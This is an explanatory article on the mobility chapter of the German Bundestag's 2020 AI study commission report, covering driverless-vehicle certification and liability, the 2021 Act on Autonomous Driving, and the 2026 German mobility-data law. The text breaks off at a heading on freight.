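# The mobility chapter of the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

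## What is the mobility chapter, and who wrote it?

"AI and Mobility" (*KI und Mobilität*) is a chapter in the final report on artificial intelligence that a commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, completed in October 2020. It covers the use of AI in road, rail, air and water transport and makes recommendations to lawmakers and the government on each. Thirteen full and four deputy members, most of them parliamentarians, worked on it from October 2019 to July 2020 under the liberal politician Daniela Kluckert. The chapter is not binding, but German and European laws have since addressed several of the issues it covered, including liability for driverless cars and access to transport data.

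### What a study commission can and cannot do

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body in which members of the Bundestag sit together with outside experts. In a brochure, the Bundestag describes their main task as advising parliament by gathering and evaluating information on the effects of technical, economic and social developments, showing where it might regulate, and drafting recommendations for political decisions. Under section 56 of its rules of procedure (*GO-BT*), the Bundestag must set up a commission if a quarter of its members request one, and the motion must state the commission's task. The parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*, each made up of members of one party or of allied parties) try to agree on the commission's members. If they fail, each group names members in proportion to its strength.

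Others decide what happens to the commission's recommendations. A study commission's report does not lapse at the end of a parliamentary term, as unpassed bills do, but the Bundestag's committee on the rules of procedure has held that a later parliament is free to decide whether to deal with it at all. That mattered for the AI report because a newly elected Bundestag was sitting within a year of its publication. In a question to the federal government, which the Bundestag (2020) printed with the reply in April 2020, some members had already argued that the recommendations should inform government action promptly, before anyone took steps that would be hard to reverse and might run against the common good.

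### The commission on artificial intelligence

The commission's full name was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". Parliament established it on 26 June 2018 according to the English executive summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020), or on 28 June according to the government's reply of April 2020. Its task was to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment, and to develop recommendations for lawmakers.

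The commission had 38 members, 19 from parliament and 19 from outside, although the rules of procedure suggest at most nine outside experts. Two of its members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the Social Democrat René Röspel, later compiled passages from the report for trade-union readers, with page references. In their introduction, Schröder and Röspel (2020) count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, and about 800 pages of text. They also count 71 dissenting votes (*Sondervoten*, signed statements in which members reject or qualify what the majority adopted) and six replies to them.

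The commission handed over the report on 28 October 2020, and the Bundestag published it as Drucksache (numbered parliamentary paper) 19/23700. On the same day, Röspel (2020) wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* that the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years. Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, praised the report as a mammoth work and a work of reference. This praise was for the report's breadth, as it was too early to judge its effects.

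Six project groups did most of the detailed work. They covered business, government, health, work (together with education and research), mobility and media. According to the Bundestag's official list of members, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), each of the six parliamentary groups then in the Bundestag chaired one project group. The full commission dealt with questions that cut across all fields, such as data, law and sustainability, in a general part at the front of the report. The mobility chapter therefore contains only part of what the commission said about, for example, data protection.

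The groups worked in two rounds. By December 2019 three of them had results, and Röspel (2019), in *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein*, announced the publication of their interim summaries and called it the halfway point. The mobility group had only begun meeting that October.

### Project group 5

The group's official name was "AI and Mobility (Energy, Logistics, Environment)". The main record of its membership and work is a seven-page paper of 7 September 2020, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). Several members were replaced in January 2020, about halfway through the group's work.

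| Parliamentary group | Members of parliament | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer, Christoph Bernstiel (until January 2020), Felix Schreiner (from January 2020); deputies: Ulrich Lange (until January 2020), Hans-Peter Friedrich (from January 2020) | Wolfgang Ecker, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | Arno Klare, Falko Mohrs, Klaus Mindrup (from January 2020) | Lothar Schröder (until January 2020) |
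| AfD (right-wing populists) | Peter Felser | Knut Löschke |
| FDP (liberals) | Daniela Kluckert (chair); deputy: Manuel Höferlin | none |
| Die Linke (the Left) | Anke Domscheit-Berg; deputy: Andreas Wagner | none |
| Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (Greens) | Dieter Janecek | Hannah Bast (deputy) |

Experts made up half of the full commission but a smaller share of this group. After Schröder left and a member of parliament took over the seat, only three of the thirteen full members came from outside parliament: Ecker, Wieczorek and Löschke. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who governed together at the time, held eight of the thirteen full seats. If they agreed with each other, they could outvote the opposition on any passage, even though an opposition party held the chair. The September paper gives only the majority's position, but members could attach their dissenting votes to the final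 report.

By November 2023, Kluckert was parliamentary state secretary, a kind of junior minister, in the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, according to committee minutes in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung vom 15. November 2023* (2023).

The experts' professional backgrounds are harder to document than their names, though Schröder's is clear. He represented the trade unions on the commission and had sat on the national executive board of ver.di, the large service-sector union, until September 2019, just before the mobility group began to meet. A later OECD report on AI in Germany lists Wieczorek under the software company SAP, so he probably worked there in 2020. For Ecker, Löschke and Bast, the official lists give the title of professor and a parliamentary group, but no employer. In Germany the title does not by itself imply a full-time university post, so it does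 not establish whether the three worked in industry or academia.

### How the chapter is built

The chapter starts on page 367 of the report. The media chapter is under way by page 423, which leaves at most some fifty-five pages for all of transport. After a short version, preliminary remarks and an introduction come the thematic sections, in this order:

- the future of mobility
- intermodality and platforms (intermodality means combining several means of transport in one journey or delivery; the platforms are the digital services through which people find and book them)
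- road transport
- rail transport
- air transport
- water transport
- overarching topics, namely the economy, competition and urban development

Each section has its own recommendations, for both passengers and freight. The sections roughly follow the order of the group's meetings. In its session on the future of mobility, which prepared for the later ones, the group asked what AI could contribute to a vision of transport that was climate-friendly, environmentally friendly, comfortable, socially just, barrier-free and affordable for everyone. Energy and the environment appear in the group's official name, but neither has its own section. They come up in the other sections, for instance in the warning that AI might cause rebound effects, in which more traffic and more data processing offset the savings.

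Eight recommendations that apply to all of transport come before the thematic ones. Under these, policymakers should treat mobility as a whole instead of one means of transport at a time, start from people's needs, extend digital networks, regulate the use of data, fund research and test sites, create a clear legal framework, keep competition fair, and do all this at the European level where possible. The short version on pages 367 to 370 contains these eight and the main recommendations from each thematic section. It is almost word for word the same as the paper of 7 September. The passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce from the printed report differ from that paper only in headings and small points of style, so the majority's main recommendations did not change in the final seven weeks. The recommendations cited below follow the short version; the thematic sections go into more detail.

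Many of the eight could appear in a report on almost any digital technology, but the group also gave a reason for writing about transport in particular. It chose fields where AI was already in successful use, promised particular benefit, or was likely to need new legal rules. Driverless vehicles most obviously meet the last criterion, and liability is the only legal question that the short version specifically calls significant and complex.

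### The pandemic in the middle of the work

Covid-19 arrived halfway through the group's meetings. The commission moved its sessions to video conferences, cancelled its planned focus groups and gave up a delegation trip to Russia and Finland. The larger problem for a chapter about transport was that traffic collapsed in places, so steady growth was not a safe starting point in the summer of 2020. The section on the future of mobility opens with growth figures from a 2017 survey, which found that people in Germany covered about 3.2 billion kilometres a day, four percent more than in 2008, and that work-related distances had risen by 13 percent.

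The group addressed this in a note at the end of its September paper. It conceded that some of the chapter's forecasts no longer held, particularly for aviation and the car industry but also for rail and local public transport. There were no sound studies yet on whether the old trends would continue or return, or whether people would permanently change how they travel. The group maintained that its core statements and recommendations, taken as a whole, were unaffected. It said their urgency had changed, and that later studies should be used to decide which to tackle first.

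That position is convenient, but it is reasonable for most of the recommendations. Whether Germany needs better mobile networks or a clear liability rule does not depend much on how many people fly in a given year. The position is weaker for rail, because the group attributed the main difficulties there largely to an overloaded network, and passenger numbers affect that load. The group also left the order of priorities to future research, so lawmakers received a long list with little guidance on where to begin.

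### What the commission meant by "AI"

The commission deliberately described artificial intelligence instead of defining it. Members repeatedly criticised the term as awkward and emotionally charged. On pages 48 to 50 of the report, which Schröder and Röspel excerpt, the commission describes AI systems as intelligent systems of hardware, software or both that people design to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. The systems take in data, analyse it and respond with suitable behaviour. If such a system acts through a technical body, as a robot does, the commission calls it embodied AI.

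The commission then focused its report mainly on *learning* systems, which it calls "AI systems". Developers do the initial set-up, and the system then works out from data how to perform a task, adjusting how it operates as it learns. People often find the resulting behaviour hard to follow. The commission also considered only systems that were already in use or looked realistic within a few years. In 2020 it thought AI was very unlikely to come near human abilities in the short or medium term, which is why the mobility chapter is more about timetables, sensors and spare parts than about machines that reason.

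In cars, the narrowing distinguishes motor control, which takes ordinary engineering formulas, from tasks such as recognising a cyclist in a camera image, which use learning systems to find patterns. Nobody can test every possible traffic situation in advance, so a carmaker has to show in some other way that a learning system is safe. The group thought research on such proof had barely begun.

### Levels of driving automation

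People use "self-driving" for anything from a car that keeps its lane on the motorway to a driverless taxi. Engineers sort these vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5 drawn up by SAE International, a professional association for vehicle engineering. *Technische Aspekte des Autonomen Fahrens* (2026), a paper by the parliamentary research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the scale with descriptions from a Fraunhofer research institute. At level 0 the human does everything. At level 1 the car helps with speed, as cruise control does. At level 2 it can also steer, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to step in.

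At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain situations, such as a traffic jam on the motorway. The driver may stop watching, but has to take back control when the car signals, usually within a few seconds. At level 4 the car also drives itself only in certain situations or within a defined area, but it can bring itself to safety at any time, for example by stopping at the roadside, so safety no longer depends on a driver stepping in. At level 5 the car can drive itself in any situation.

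The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest when something goes wrong. In fog too thick for its sensors, a level 3 car needs the human to take over, and that person may have been reading and have only seconds to grasp the situation. A level 4 car slows down and pulls over by itself. Because the backup is a person at level 3 and the machine at level 4, legislators have to treat the two differently when assigning duties and liability. A robotaxi that serves only one city centre under remote supervision counts as level 4, even if it looks fully driverless.

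Edwin Kamau of the Cologne University of Applied Sciences points out in the research service's paper that real vehicles do not always fit neatly into one level. The levels also do not measure how much AI a car contains. Mercedes presented a level 3 system for its S-Class in 2021, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote a newspaper report that this first generation did not yet run on AI software and failed with customers. If that is right, a car could reach level 3 and still fall largely outside what the commission meant by AI.

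The short version of the mobility chapter uses the term "autonomous driving" throughout without specifying a level on the scale. However, the self-driving public transport that the group wanted more of in rural areas would be level 4 if it ran on fixed routes without a driver on board.

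## What does the chapter recommend for driverless vehicles, and what did the law do?

The mobility group wanted driverless vehicles to move from trials into everyday service, especially in rural public transport. It also wanted lawmakers to add new rules only where existing ones were inadequate. Less than two years after the report, Germany had a law and an ordinance for driverless services. In April 2026, however, no vehicle held the permanent permit these rules provide for.

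### Research, test fields and rural pilots

The short version's recommendations for road transport all concern research. On page 369, which Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the group asked industry, research institutes and public authorities to cooperate more closely. It also said that ministries should agree on priorities and coordinate their funding, and that the funding rules for universities should make it easier for smaller firms and authorities to join projects. The group set no date or target figure, so it is hard to judge whether anyone followed this advice.

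The group's recommendations for all of transport include test fields, which are public roads, regions or facilities where developers may try new technology under special conditions. The group wanted these linked across Europe if possible. It expected trials to make new systems safer and more efficient and to win over the public, so that products would reach regular operation (permanent service under ordinary permits) sooner.

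In 2026 the AfD parliamentary group asked the federal government which sites of this kind it was funding. In its answer of 29 June, *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government said it currently funded none, but it listed six programmes and projects in three ministries, worth about €415 million together. The transport ministry's €128 million for autonomous and connected driving in public transport runs out in December 2026. Ministries have therefore kept funding projects, but not the linked test sites the chapter recommends. The government is also having researchers study public acceptance, but it had no results yet, so the hope that trials would build trust is still unconfirmed.

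The link to European action is also weak. In 2024 the car supplier Continental was still complaining that it could not easily move test vehicles between EU countries. On 8 June 2026 Germany and sixteen other member states signed a declaration of intent to coordinate the development of driverless vehicles and their use in regular traffic.

The group was most concrete about the countryside, where it wanted planners to set a firm goal of turning public transport pilots into regular services, for example on fixed routes between transport hubs. Fixed routes suit the technology because engineers can study every junction beforehand. In its national strategy, *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (Bundesregierung, 2024), the federal government later set the wider goal of regular operation throughout Germany, with an emphasis on local public transport and freight.

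### Certifying systems that learn

On page 370, the group recommended that certification of AI systems should, for the time being, start from existing standards for non-AI systems. It argued that new standards would slow development unnecessarily, while existing ones would leave more technical solutions open and could be supplemented later if necessary. The group also called for a research programme on verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what is needed in real use), a field it considered almost unexplored. The programme would be tied to basic research at the German Research Foundation (DFG).

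These two recommendations are in some tension. If nobody yet knows how to show that a learned component is safe, a certificate under an older standard can only cover something other than that component's safety.

The group did not name a standard, but for cars the obvious candidate is ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers who follow it list how brakes, steering, sensors or computers can fail, and show that the vehicle detects each failure and responds safely. A driverless shuttle needs this as much as any bus does. But software that recognises cyclists in camera images can miss one even when every part is working as designed. Nobody can fully specify what a cyclist looks like at dusk, half hidden by a parked van, so engineers cannot verify the software against a complete specification.

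Test driving is not enough to show that a driverless vehicle is safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 100 million kilometres, test vehicles have to drive about 300 million kilometres without it occurring. If the software then changes, it is unclear how many of those kilometres still count as evidence.

Engineers can limit the harm a learned component may cause. In a German research project, the company STTech derived safety requirements from specific driving scenarios, analysed missed and false detections, studied how to restrict the area and conditions in which a vehicle may drive, and worked on monitors for the vehicle's functions. If a conventional monitor can stop the vehicle, older standards cover the part that makes the final decision, which supports the group's case. However, this works only if the monitor detects that something is wrong.

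Certification by older standards therefore shows that a vehicle copes with its own breakdowns, but not how often it misjudges the street. This omission is tolerable while a driver is watching the road and hardly matters for timetable software, but it is much more serious at level 4. The short version does not distinguish between these cases. The group also did not specify who should decide when further standards are necessary. The general part of the report offers a better test on page 64, where the commission wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk applications and base transparency requirements on how critical a system is. By that test, driverless vehicles would be among the first to need more than the old standards.

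Some of those additions have since been made. A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable safety risk in its operating area over its whole lifetime. The field is also no longer unexplored, though authorities are still working out what to test. In the KI-LOK project, the Fraunhofer-Institut für Offene Kommunikationssysteme worked on tools for verifying and validating learning systems in railway technology and on a way to get them approved. Germany's federal office for information security has finished one project on requirements for AI in mobility and is preparing another on practical test criteria for complex driving systems.

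When the AfD asked how driverless vehicles could be compared scientifically with human drivers, the federal government replied that a vehicle must demonstrate the required safety in every test case, under internationally agreed approval rules. That is a sensible condition for a permit, but it does not answer the question, because a vehicle can pass every test case and still drive worse than a person in situations the tests don't cover.

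### Two demands on liability law

The group asked lawmakers for clear liability rules, so that courts would rarely have to settle individual cases. It also asked them to check first which existing rules they could use, and whether and where the law needed adjusting. Its one concrete request on liability was for better rules in private car sharing.

The two demands are compatible where an old rule already gives a clear answer. Lawmakers then keep the rule, and the check helps them find the real gaps. The demands conflict where an old rule works only because judges supply the details. Product liability, for instance, depends on whether a product was defective. If lawmakers regard that rule as sufficient, they leave the courts to decide how well a shuttle must recognise cyclists. To keep court rulings few, they have to define this in advance, before anyone has much experience with such vehicles.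 The group did not say which demand should take priority.

### Who is liable on German roads

German law lets accident victims seek compensation from several parties. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey of the law and the market by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes this system.

The first is the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*StVG*), the keeper must pay for injury and damage arising from the operation of the vehicle, even if nobody was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a failure of the vehicle's automation. The Act caps the amount the keeper must pay in exchange for this strict liability.

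The driver is also liable, but only if at fault. The law presumes fault unless the driver proves that they took proper care. In a level 3 car, the driver can be at fault for taking over too late after the car's signal, or after it ought to be obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The car records its position, the times the system was active and any requests to take over, so that a court can tell a late reaction from a technical failure.

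Compulsory insurance backs both. Victims can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer without waiting for the keeper, driver and manufacturer to settle who caused the accident.

Claims against the manufacturer are harder to make. Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault, but the injured person has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Lawyers also disputed for years whether software was a product at all. The shuttle clearly is, so the dispute mattered mainly for firms that supply only the software. A new EU directive, in force since December 2024, ends the dispute by defining software as a product. It also eases the burden of proof where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, and it covers only products that come onto the market after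 that date. At the end of May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Germany's version was still a ministry draft from September 2025.

This dispute illustrates the tension in the group's position. A lawmaker reluctant to legislate could have left the existing rule alone because it was usable, but only new legislation made it clear.

### The 2021 Act and the 2022 ordinance

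Parliament had legislated for level 3 cars in 2017. The Act on Autonomous Driving followed in 2021 and opened public roads to level 4 vehicles. The transport committee wrote in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) that the act was meant to go beyond the trials of driverless vehicles that were already possible. A government ordinance of June 2022, the *AFGBV*, added the detailed procedure.

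Before registering a vehicle, an operator must get an operating permit for it from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (*KBA*) and have the operating area approved by the responsible authority in the federal state. The operating area is a defined stretch of public road outside which the vehicle may not drive itself. The Act does not prescribe the size or form of an operating area, because lawmakers wanted to allow many kinds. In 2024 the transport ministry published a guide with recommended criteria so that the states would judge applications alike.

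The vehicle must handle all driving within its operating area without constant supervision and obey traffic law by itself. If it cannot avoid harm, it must put human life first, and it may not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. It must recognise its own limits. When it reaches one or loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights.

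A person called the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) takes over part of the driver's role from outside the vehicle. The supervisor can switch off the driving system and approve a manoeuvre that the stopped vehicle proposes, such as passing a lorry that blocks the lane. The vehicle also checks manoeuvres from the supervisor and must not carry out one that would endanger people. The supervisor therefore does not steer. Remote steering is a separate technology, for which the government issued an ordinance in 2025.

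Keepers have to maintain the vehicle regularly, check it every day before departure and store data that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident. It is unclear how much of this data insurers may see, because data protection law tends to restrict access.

Much of this resembles what the mobility group had asked for. Operating areas allow the fixed routes it suggested for the countryside, and lawmakers kept the existing liability of the vehicle's keeper instead of creating a new system. But a ministry could have written the same bill without the chapter, so the resemblance does not show that the chapter led to the law. The government's bill is dated 9 March 2021, little more than four months after the commission handed over its report, and it built on the law of 2017. The committee justified the bill by pointing to the technology's rapid development.

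### A worked example

Suppose a shuttle on a fixed rural route fails to recognise a cyclist and hits her, although she did nothing wrong. Her lifelong care and lost earnings come to €7 million.

In October 2020 the shuttle could run only as a trial, with an attendant on board who could stop it, as was usual. The transport company was the keeper, so its insurer would have paid, but only up to the ordinary cap of €5 million. The attendant would probably have counted as the driver. The law would then have presumed him at fault, but his liability had the same cap. For the remaining €2 million, the cyclist would have had to prove negligence under general tort law or a defect in the shuttle. She could also have argued for the higher cap of €10 million, which parliament had introduced in 2017 for level 3 functions. It was unclear whether that cap covered a trial shuttle of this kind, so a court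 would have had to decide, which the group wanted to avoid.

If the shuttle has a permit under the 2021 Act, the liability cap for driverless operation is €10 million, so the insurer owes the full €7 million. Nobody on board counts as a driver. The technical supervisor is liable only if the cyclist proves negligence, but the cyclist no longer needs to claim against the supervisor.

| | October 2020, trial with attendant | Now, with a permit under the 2021 Act |
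|---|---|---|
| Keeper, through the insurer | strict liability up to €5 million | strict liability up to €10 million |
| Attendant or supervisor | attendant presumed at fault, up to €5 million | supervisor liable only for proven fault |
| Manufacturer | liable if she proves a defect | the same, with easier proof for shuttles that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 |
| What she can count on | €5 million | €7 million |

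In 2020 the keeper of a vehicle that could not exceed 20 km/h on level ground was exempt from strict liability, and the driver was not presumed to be at fault. If the shuttle had been this slow, the cyclist would have had to prove fault or a defect to recover any damages. The 2021 Act removed this exemption for vehicles while they are driving autonomously. Checking the existing rules first, as the group advises, should uncover gaps of this kind.

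After paying the cyclist, the shuttle's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. They also expect the cost of accidents to shift gradually from keepers and insurers to manufacturers. The group's wish for few court cases has therefore largely been met for victims, but not for the companies behind the vehicle.

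### Driverless services in 2026

The second half of the example is still hypothetical. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for trials at level 3 or 4. Around 15 projects with shuttles and buses were under way in German cities, but none had moved into regular operation. One of them, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, ended in early 2026 after 58 months of research.

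The industry mostly blames the rules. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the ordinance of 2022 a milestone but says the move from trials to regular operation has stalled while other countries move faster. The association wants politicians to keep the framework but make it more practical and cheaper to use. Companies fear that the federal states will apply different procedures, and they think the qualifications required of technical supervisors and maintenance staff are too high. They also object that the EU approves driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year, on which manufacturers can hardly recover their costs.

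These complaints deserve some caution because they come from firms that would gain from lighter rules. The research service notes that the studies that seem to confirm them rely partly on the same firms' opinions. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approved level 3 systems on sale, at a surcharge of about €6,000, but at the start of 2026 both announced that they would drop them, reportedly because of high costs and weak demand. Better rules alone may likewise not create a market for shuttles.

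Companies are still developing driverless vehicles. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were aiming to launch robotaxis for business customers in Germany in 2026. That June, a self-driving minivan completed a test drive through Berlin with the inspection organisation TÜV, and the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* gave 2028 as the earliest date for its use. In September, Kizilirmak (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that German law already permits robotaxis in principle, but still treated the timing of their arrival as an open question. According to Autohaus' *Fragen & Antworten*, Tesla plans to build its driverless Cybercab near Berlin. Building the car there would not by itself make it legal to drive on German roads.

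Legal reform has been modest so far. A government bill of January 2026 would align the Road Traffic Act's terminology for level 3 with international usage. In June the government promised to develop the legal framework further but did not say how.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI in products under the EU's vehicle approval regulations from most of its direct duties (Article 2(2)). Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future approval rules for vehicles. Like the mobility group, EU lawmakers started from the existing standards for vehicles and left the rules specific to AI for later. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages therefore oversimplify when they write, following a legal journal, that the Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk and imposes strict documentation and transparency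 duties on manufacturers.

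## What does the chapter recommend for data, freight, rail, air and water transport?

Apart from driverless vehicles, the mobility group was most concerned with data. It wanted transport data to be freely available and companies to exchange it in standard formats. Germany passed a law to much the same effect in 2026, after one failed attempt. The recommendations for freight, rail, air and water transport are shorter, and in most the group asks companies or governments to speed up something they had already begun.

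### Growing traffic and rebound effects

The group judged AI by what it could do for affordable, accessible and climate-friendly transport, which is harder to achieve while traffic grows. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the group attributed the four percent rise in daily travel between 2008 and 2017 to a larger population, a stronger economy and more deliveries from online shopping. More tradespeople, carers and couriers were on the road, while private leisure travel fell slightly. Passenger route planners do little to limit this kind of growth, so it made sense for the group to include efficient freight and fewer unnecessary trips in its vision.

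The group warned of rebound effects, in which greater efficiency encourages more use and so may not lower consumption. Suppose a town's shared minibuses use AI to plan their routes, and each trip then takes 20 percent less energy. If the service becomes so convenient that people make 30 percent more trips, the minibuses use 4 percent more energy in total (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), not counting the computers' electricity. The town may still save energy overall if the new passengers would otherwise have driven. The group asked policymakers to assess such interactions and respond to them, but in the short version it did not suggest specific measures, such as pricing or limits on traffic.

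### What the group wanted for data

In the Bundestag paper of September 2020, the group called data sharing one of the dominant topics in the whole AI debate, if not the dominant one. To predict whether a bus will reach the station in time for a train, a route planner needs data on where both are now and how late they usually run. The company with the most data makes the best predictions, wins more users and so collects more data. In the general part of the report, the commission wrote that rivals with little data find it hard or even impossible to challenge such a company. They could pool their data, but many do not dare to for fear of breaking competition law.

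The group hoped that free availability and standardised exchange of data would improve intermodal travel and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. It wanted lawmakers to regulate cases where legal limits on data access conflict with the wishes of competitors or other third parties, and competition law to ensure that the exchange is fair. To stop monopolies among mobility platforms from becoming entrenched, the group suggested European rules of conduct and, in the long run, a single European legal framework. It also wanted public funding for decentralised alternatives to put pressure on companies that already dominate a market.

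"Freely available" can mean open to everyone or free of charge, and the group did not say who should pay for preparing the data. It also left unclear how much sharing should be compulsory. The Bundestag's English summary of the whole report mentions both promoting voluntary sharing and rules on access rights, in a chapter on data from which the Christian Democrats dissented.

### A data law at the second attempt

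A 2017 EU regulation lists the travel data that providers must make accessible through a national access point, a central digital interface in each country. Soderqvist (2024) explains in slides for the European Commission that a 2024 revision added more live data. The duty covers only data that already exists in machine-readable form. Germany's access point has been the Mobilithek, a transport ministry platform, since 2023.

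In 2024 the federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed a separate law on mobility data, arguing in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bereitstellung und Nutzung von Mobilitätsdaten* that modern, user-friendly and resource-saving transport services depend on good data. The industry had strong reservations, and parliament never adopted the bill. The next government took up much of the idea in December 2025, when it had to transpose a revised EU directive anyway. The Bundestag passed the new bill on 26 March 2026, three months after the EU's deadline, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let it through on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Neuregelung des Rechtsrahmens für intelligente Verkehrssysteme im Straßenverkehr* (2026). OpinioIuris' *Aktuelle Nachrichten* lists the Act in the Federal Law Gazette under 15 May.

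The Act requires providers to supply data without charge and allows anyone to use it for any commercial or non-commercial purpose.

Suppose a woman takes a bus from her village to the next town, drives a shared car to a railway station and continues by train. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) counts the bus and the train as scheduled transport and the shared car as transport on demand, for which the list of live data is different. AustriaTech, an Austrian agency for transport technology, reproduces that list. For her journey, the duties look roughly like this:

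| Part of the journey | Data that rarely changes | Live data | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | stops, timetable, fares | expected arrival, delays, cancellations, diversions, how full the bus is | long-distance coaches need not report how full they are |
| Shared car | car-sharing stations, prices | which cars are available, and where | the provider may ask who is using the data and why |
| Train | stations, timetable, fares | delays, cancellations, platforms, working lifts; in local trains also how full they are | the Act exempts data that falls under Article 10 of the EU regulation on rail passengers' rights |

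With this data, an app can warn her before she leaves home that someone else has just taken the only car near the bus stop, but it may not be able to sell her one ticket for the whole journey. Paul Schneider of the Wuppertal Institute, which researches climate and energy policy, proposed that transport companies should also have to open their ticket sales to third parties, but parliament did not include this.

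### Arguments for and against sharing

The transport committee heard seven experts in January 2026, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) summarises their positions. Felix Gündling, who runs the software firm triptix, argued, as the mobility group had, that open data lets small companies build mobility platforms too, so the market is not left to wealthy corporations. Schneider expected better transport in towns and the countryside, and cheap progress on climate targets. Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland wanted the law to go further and guarantee access without registration.

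Car-sharing companies had the most to lose from sharing live data. Their association, the Bundesverband Carsharing, counts 45,400 vehicles, 5.5 million registered users and 295 providers in Germany in *Rechtsfolgen der IVSG-Novelle für die Carsharing-Branche und Formulierungsvorschläge* (2026), and attributes the industry's success to know-how built up over years. Live data can reveal some of this know-how. A rival that checks the location of every available car once a minute can see where cars disappear from the map and where they return. After a few months, it knows which streets are worth serving, and when, without having run any cars there. In *IVSG-Novelle* (2025), the association had asked that outsiders be allowed to use the data only for travel information.

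Other companies objected mainly to having to provide data for free. The public transport operators' association, VDV (2024), had said of the earlier bill that its members were willing to share data with outside firms and researchers, but voluntarily, by contract and for payment. BMW's representative told the committee that services can't use raw data from cars until someone has processed it, which costs money. The government (Bundesregierung) estimated in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Rechtsrahmens für intelligente Verkehrssysteme im Straßenverkehr* (2025) that businesses would have to spend about €51 million a year, plus a one-time €34 million.

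Parliament kept the data open for every purpose, which it believed EU law required, and added some protection. A company that supplies data may now require users to register and state their purpose. If it suspects misuse, it can take legal action under the laws on trade secrets and unfair competition, and the operator of the access point can block the user in the meantime. Travel information services must also present the data neutrally and completely, so a search engine may not list its business partners' offers first to favor them.

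This gives car-sharing companies weak protection, because they have to notice the misuse first, and a competitor can give "travel information" as its purpose. But the association's proposal would have shut out researchers and city planners as well as competitors. The law has no fines for companies that supply no data, though an evaluation after five years is to consider whether they are needed.

Privacy is a smaller problem for timetables than for shared cars. A provider does not publish its customers' names, but neighbours in a village with one shared car may work out who took it and for how long. The Act requires those who process personal data to anonymise it if that is possible and still serves the purpose. Otherwise they should replace names with codes where possible. The study commission had also suggested examining whether deliberately identifying people in anonymised data should become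 a crime, which it was not in 2020.

### The Data Act, platform rules and Gaia-X

The EU Data Act applies to data that connected products record while people use them. The user of a car, for example, can demand this data from the manufacturer and have it passed on to an independent garage, though nobody may use it to develop a competing car. The user can thus largely settle the conflict the group described between a company that controls data and others that want it. According to Bitkom, the Act came into force in January 2024 and has generally applied since September 2025. Access is only part of the difficulty, since 61 percent of companies in a Bitkom survey made little or no use of the data they already had.

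The Digital Markets Act of 2022 introduced European rules of conduct for platforms, but it applies only to very large companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. It covers Google Maps but not a dominant regional booking app, so the group's proposal for mobility platforms has become law only for the largest companies.

The group praised Gaia-X as a good example of a European approach. Germany started this project for a connected data infrastructure and pursued it with France. It develops common rules and standards that let companies exchange data across cloud services and still control who uses it. MobiData BW's *Factsheet Datenbereitstellungspflichten*, from the state of Baden-Württemberg's mobility data platform, describes the Mobility Data Space as part of Gaia-X. The Mobility Data Space is a protected marketplace where companies offer transport data that they do not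 want to give away. BMW said in its statement to the Bundestag on the new law that it shares commercial data by Gaia-X standards through this marketplace and Catena-X, a similar network.

The idea has therefore found some use in transport. But sellers in a marketplace choose their customers and set their prices, whereas the group wanted free availability. Free availability came through the legal duty to supply data to the Mobilithek.

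### Freight and shipping

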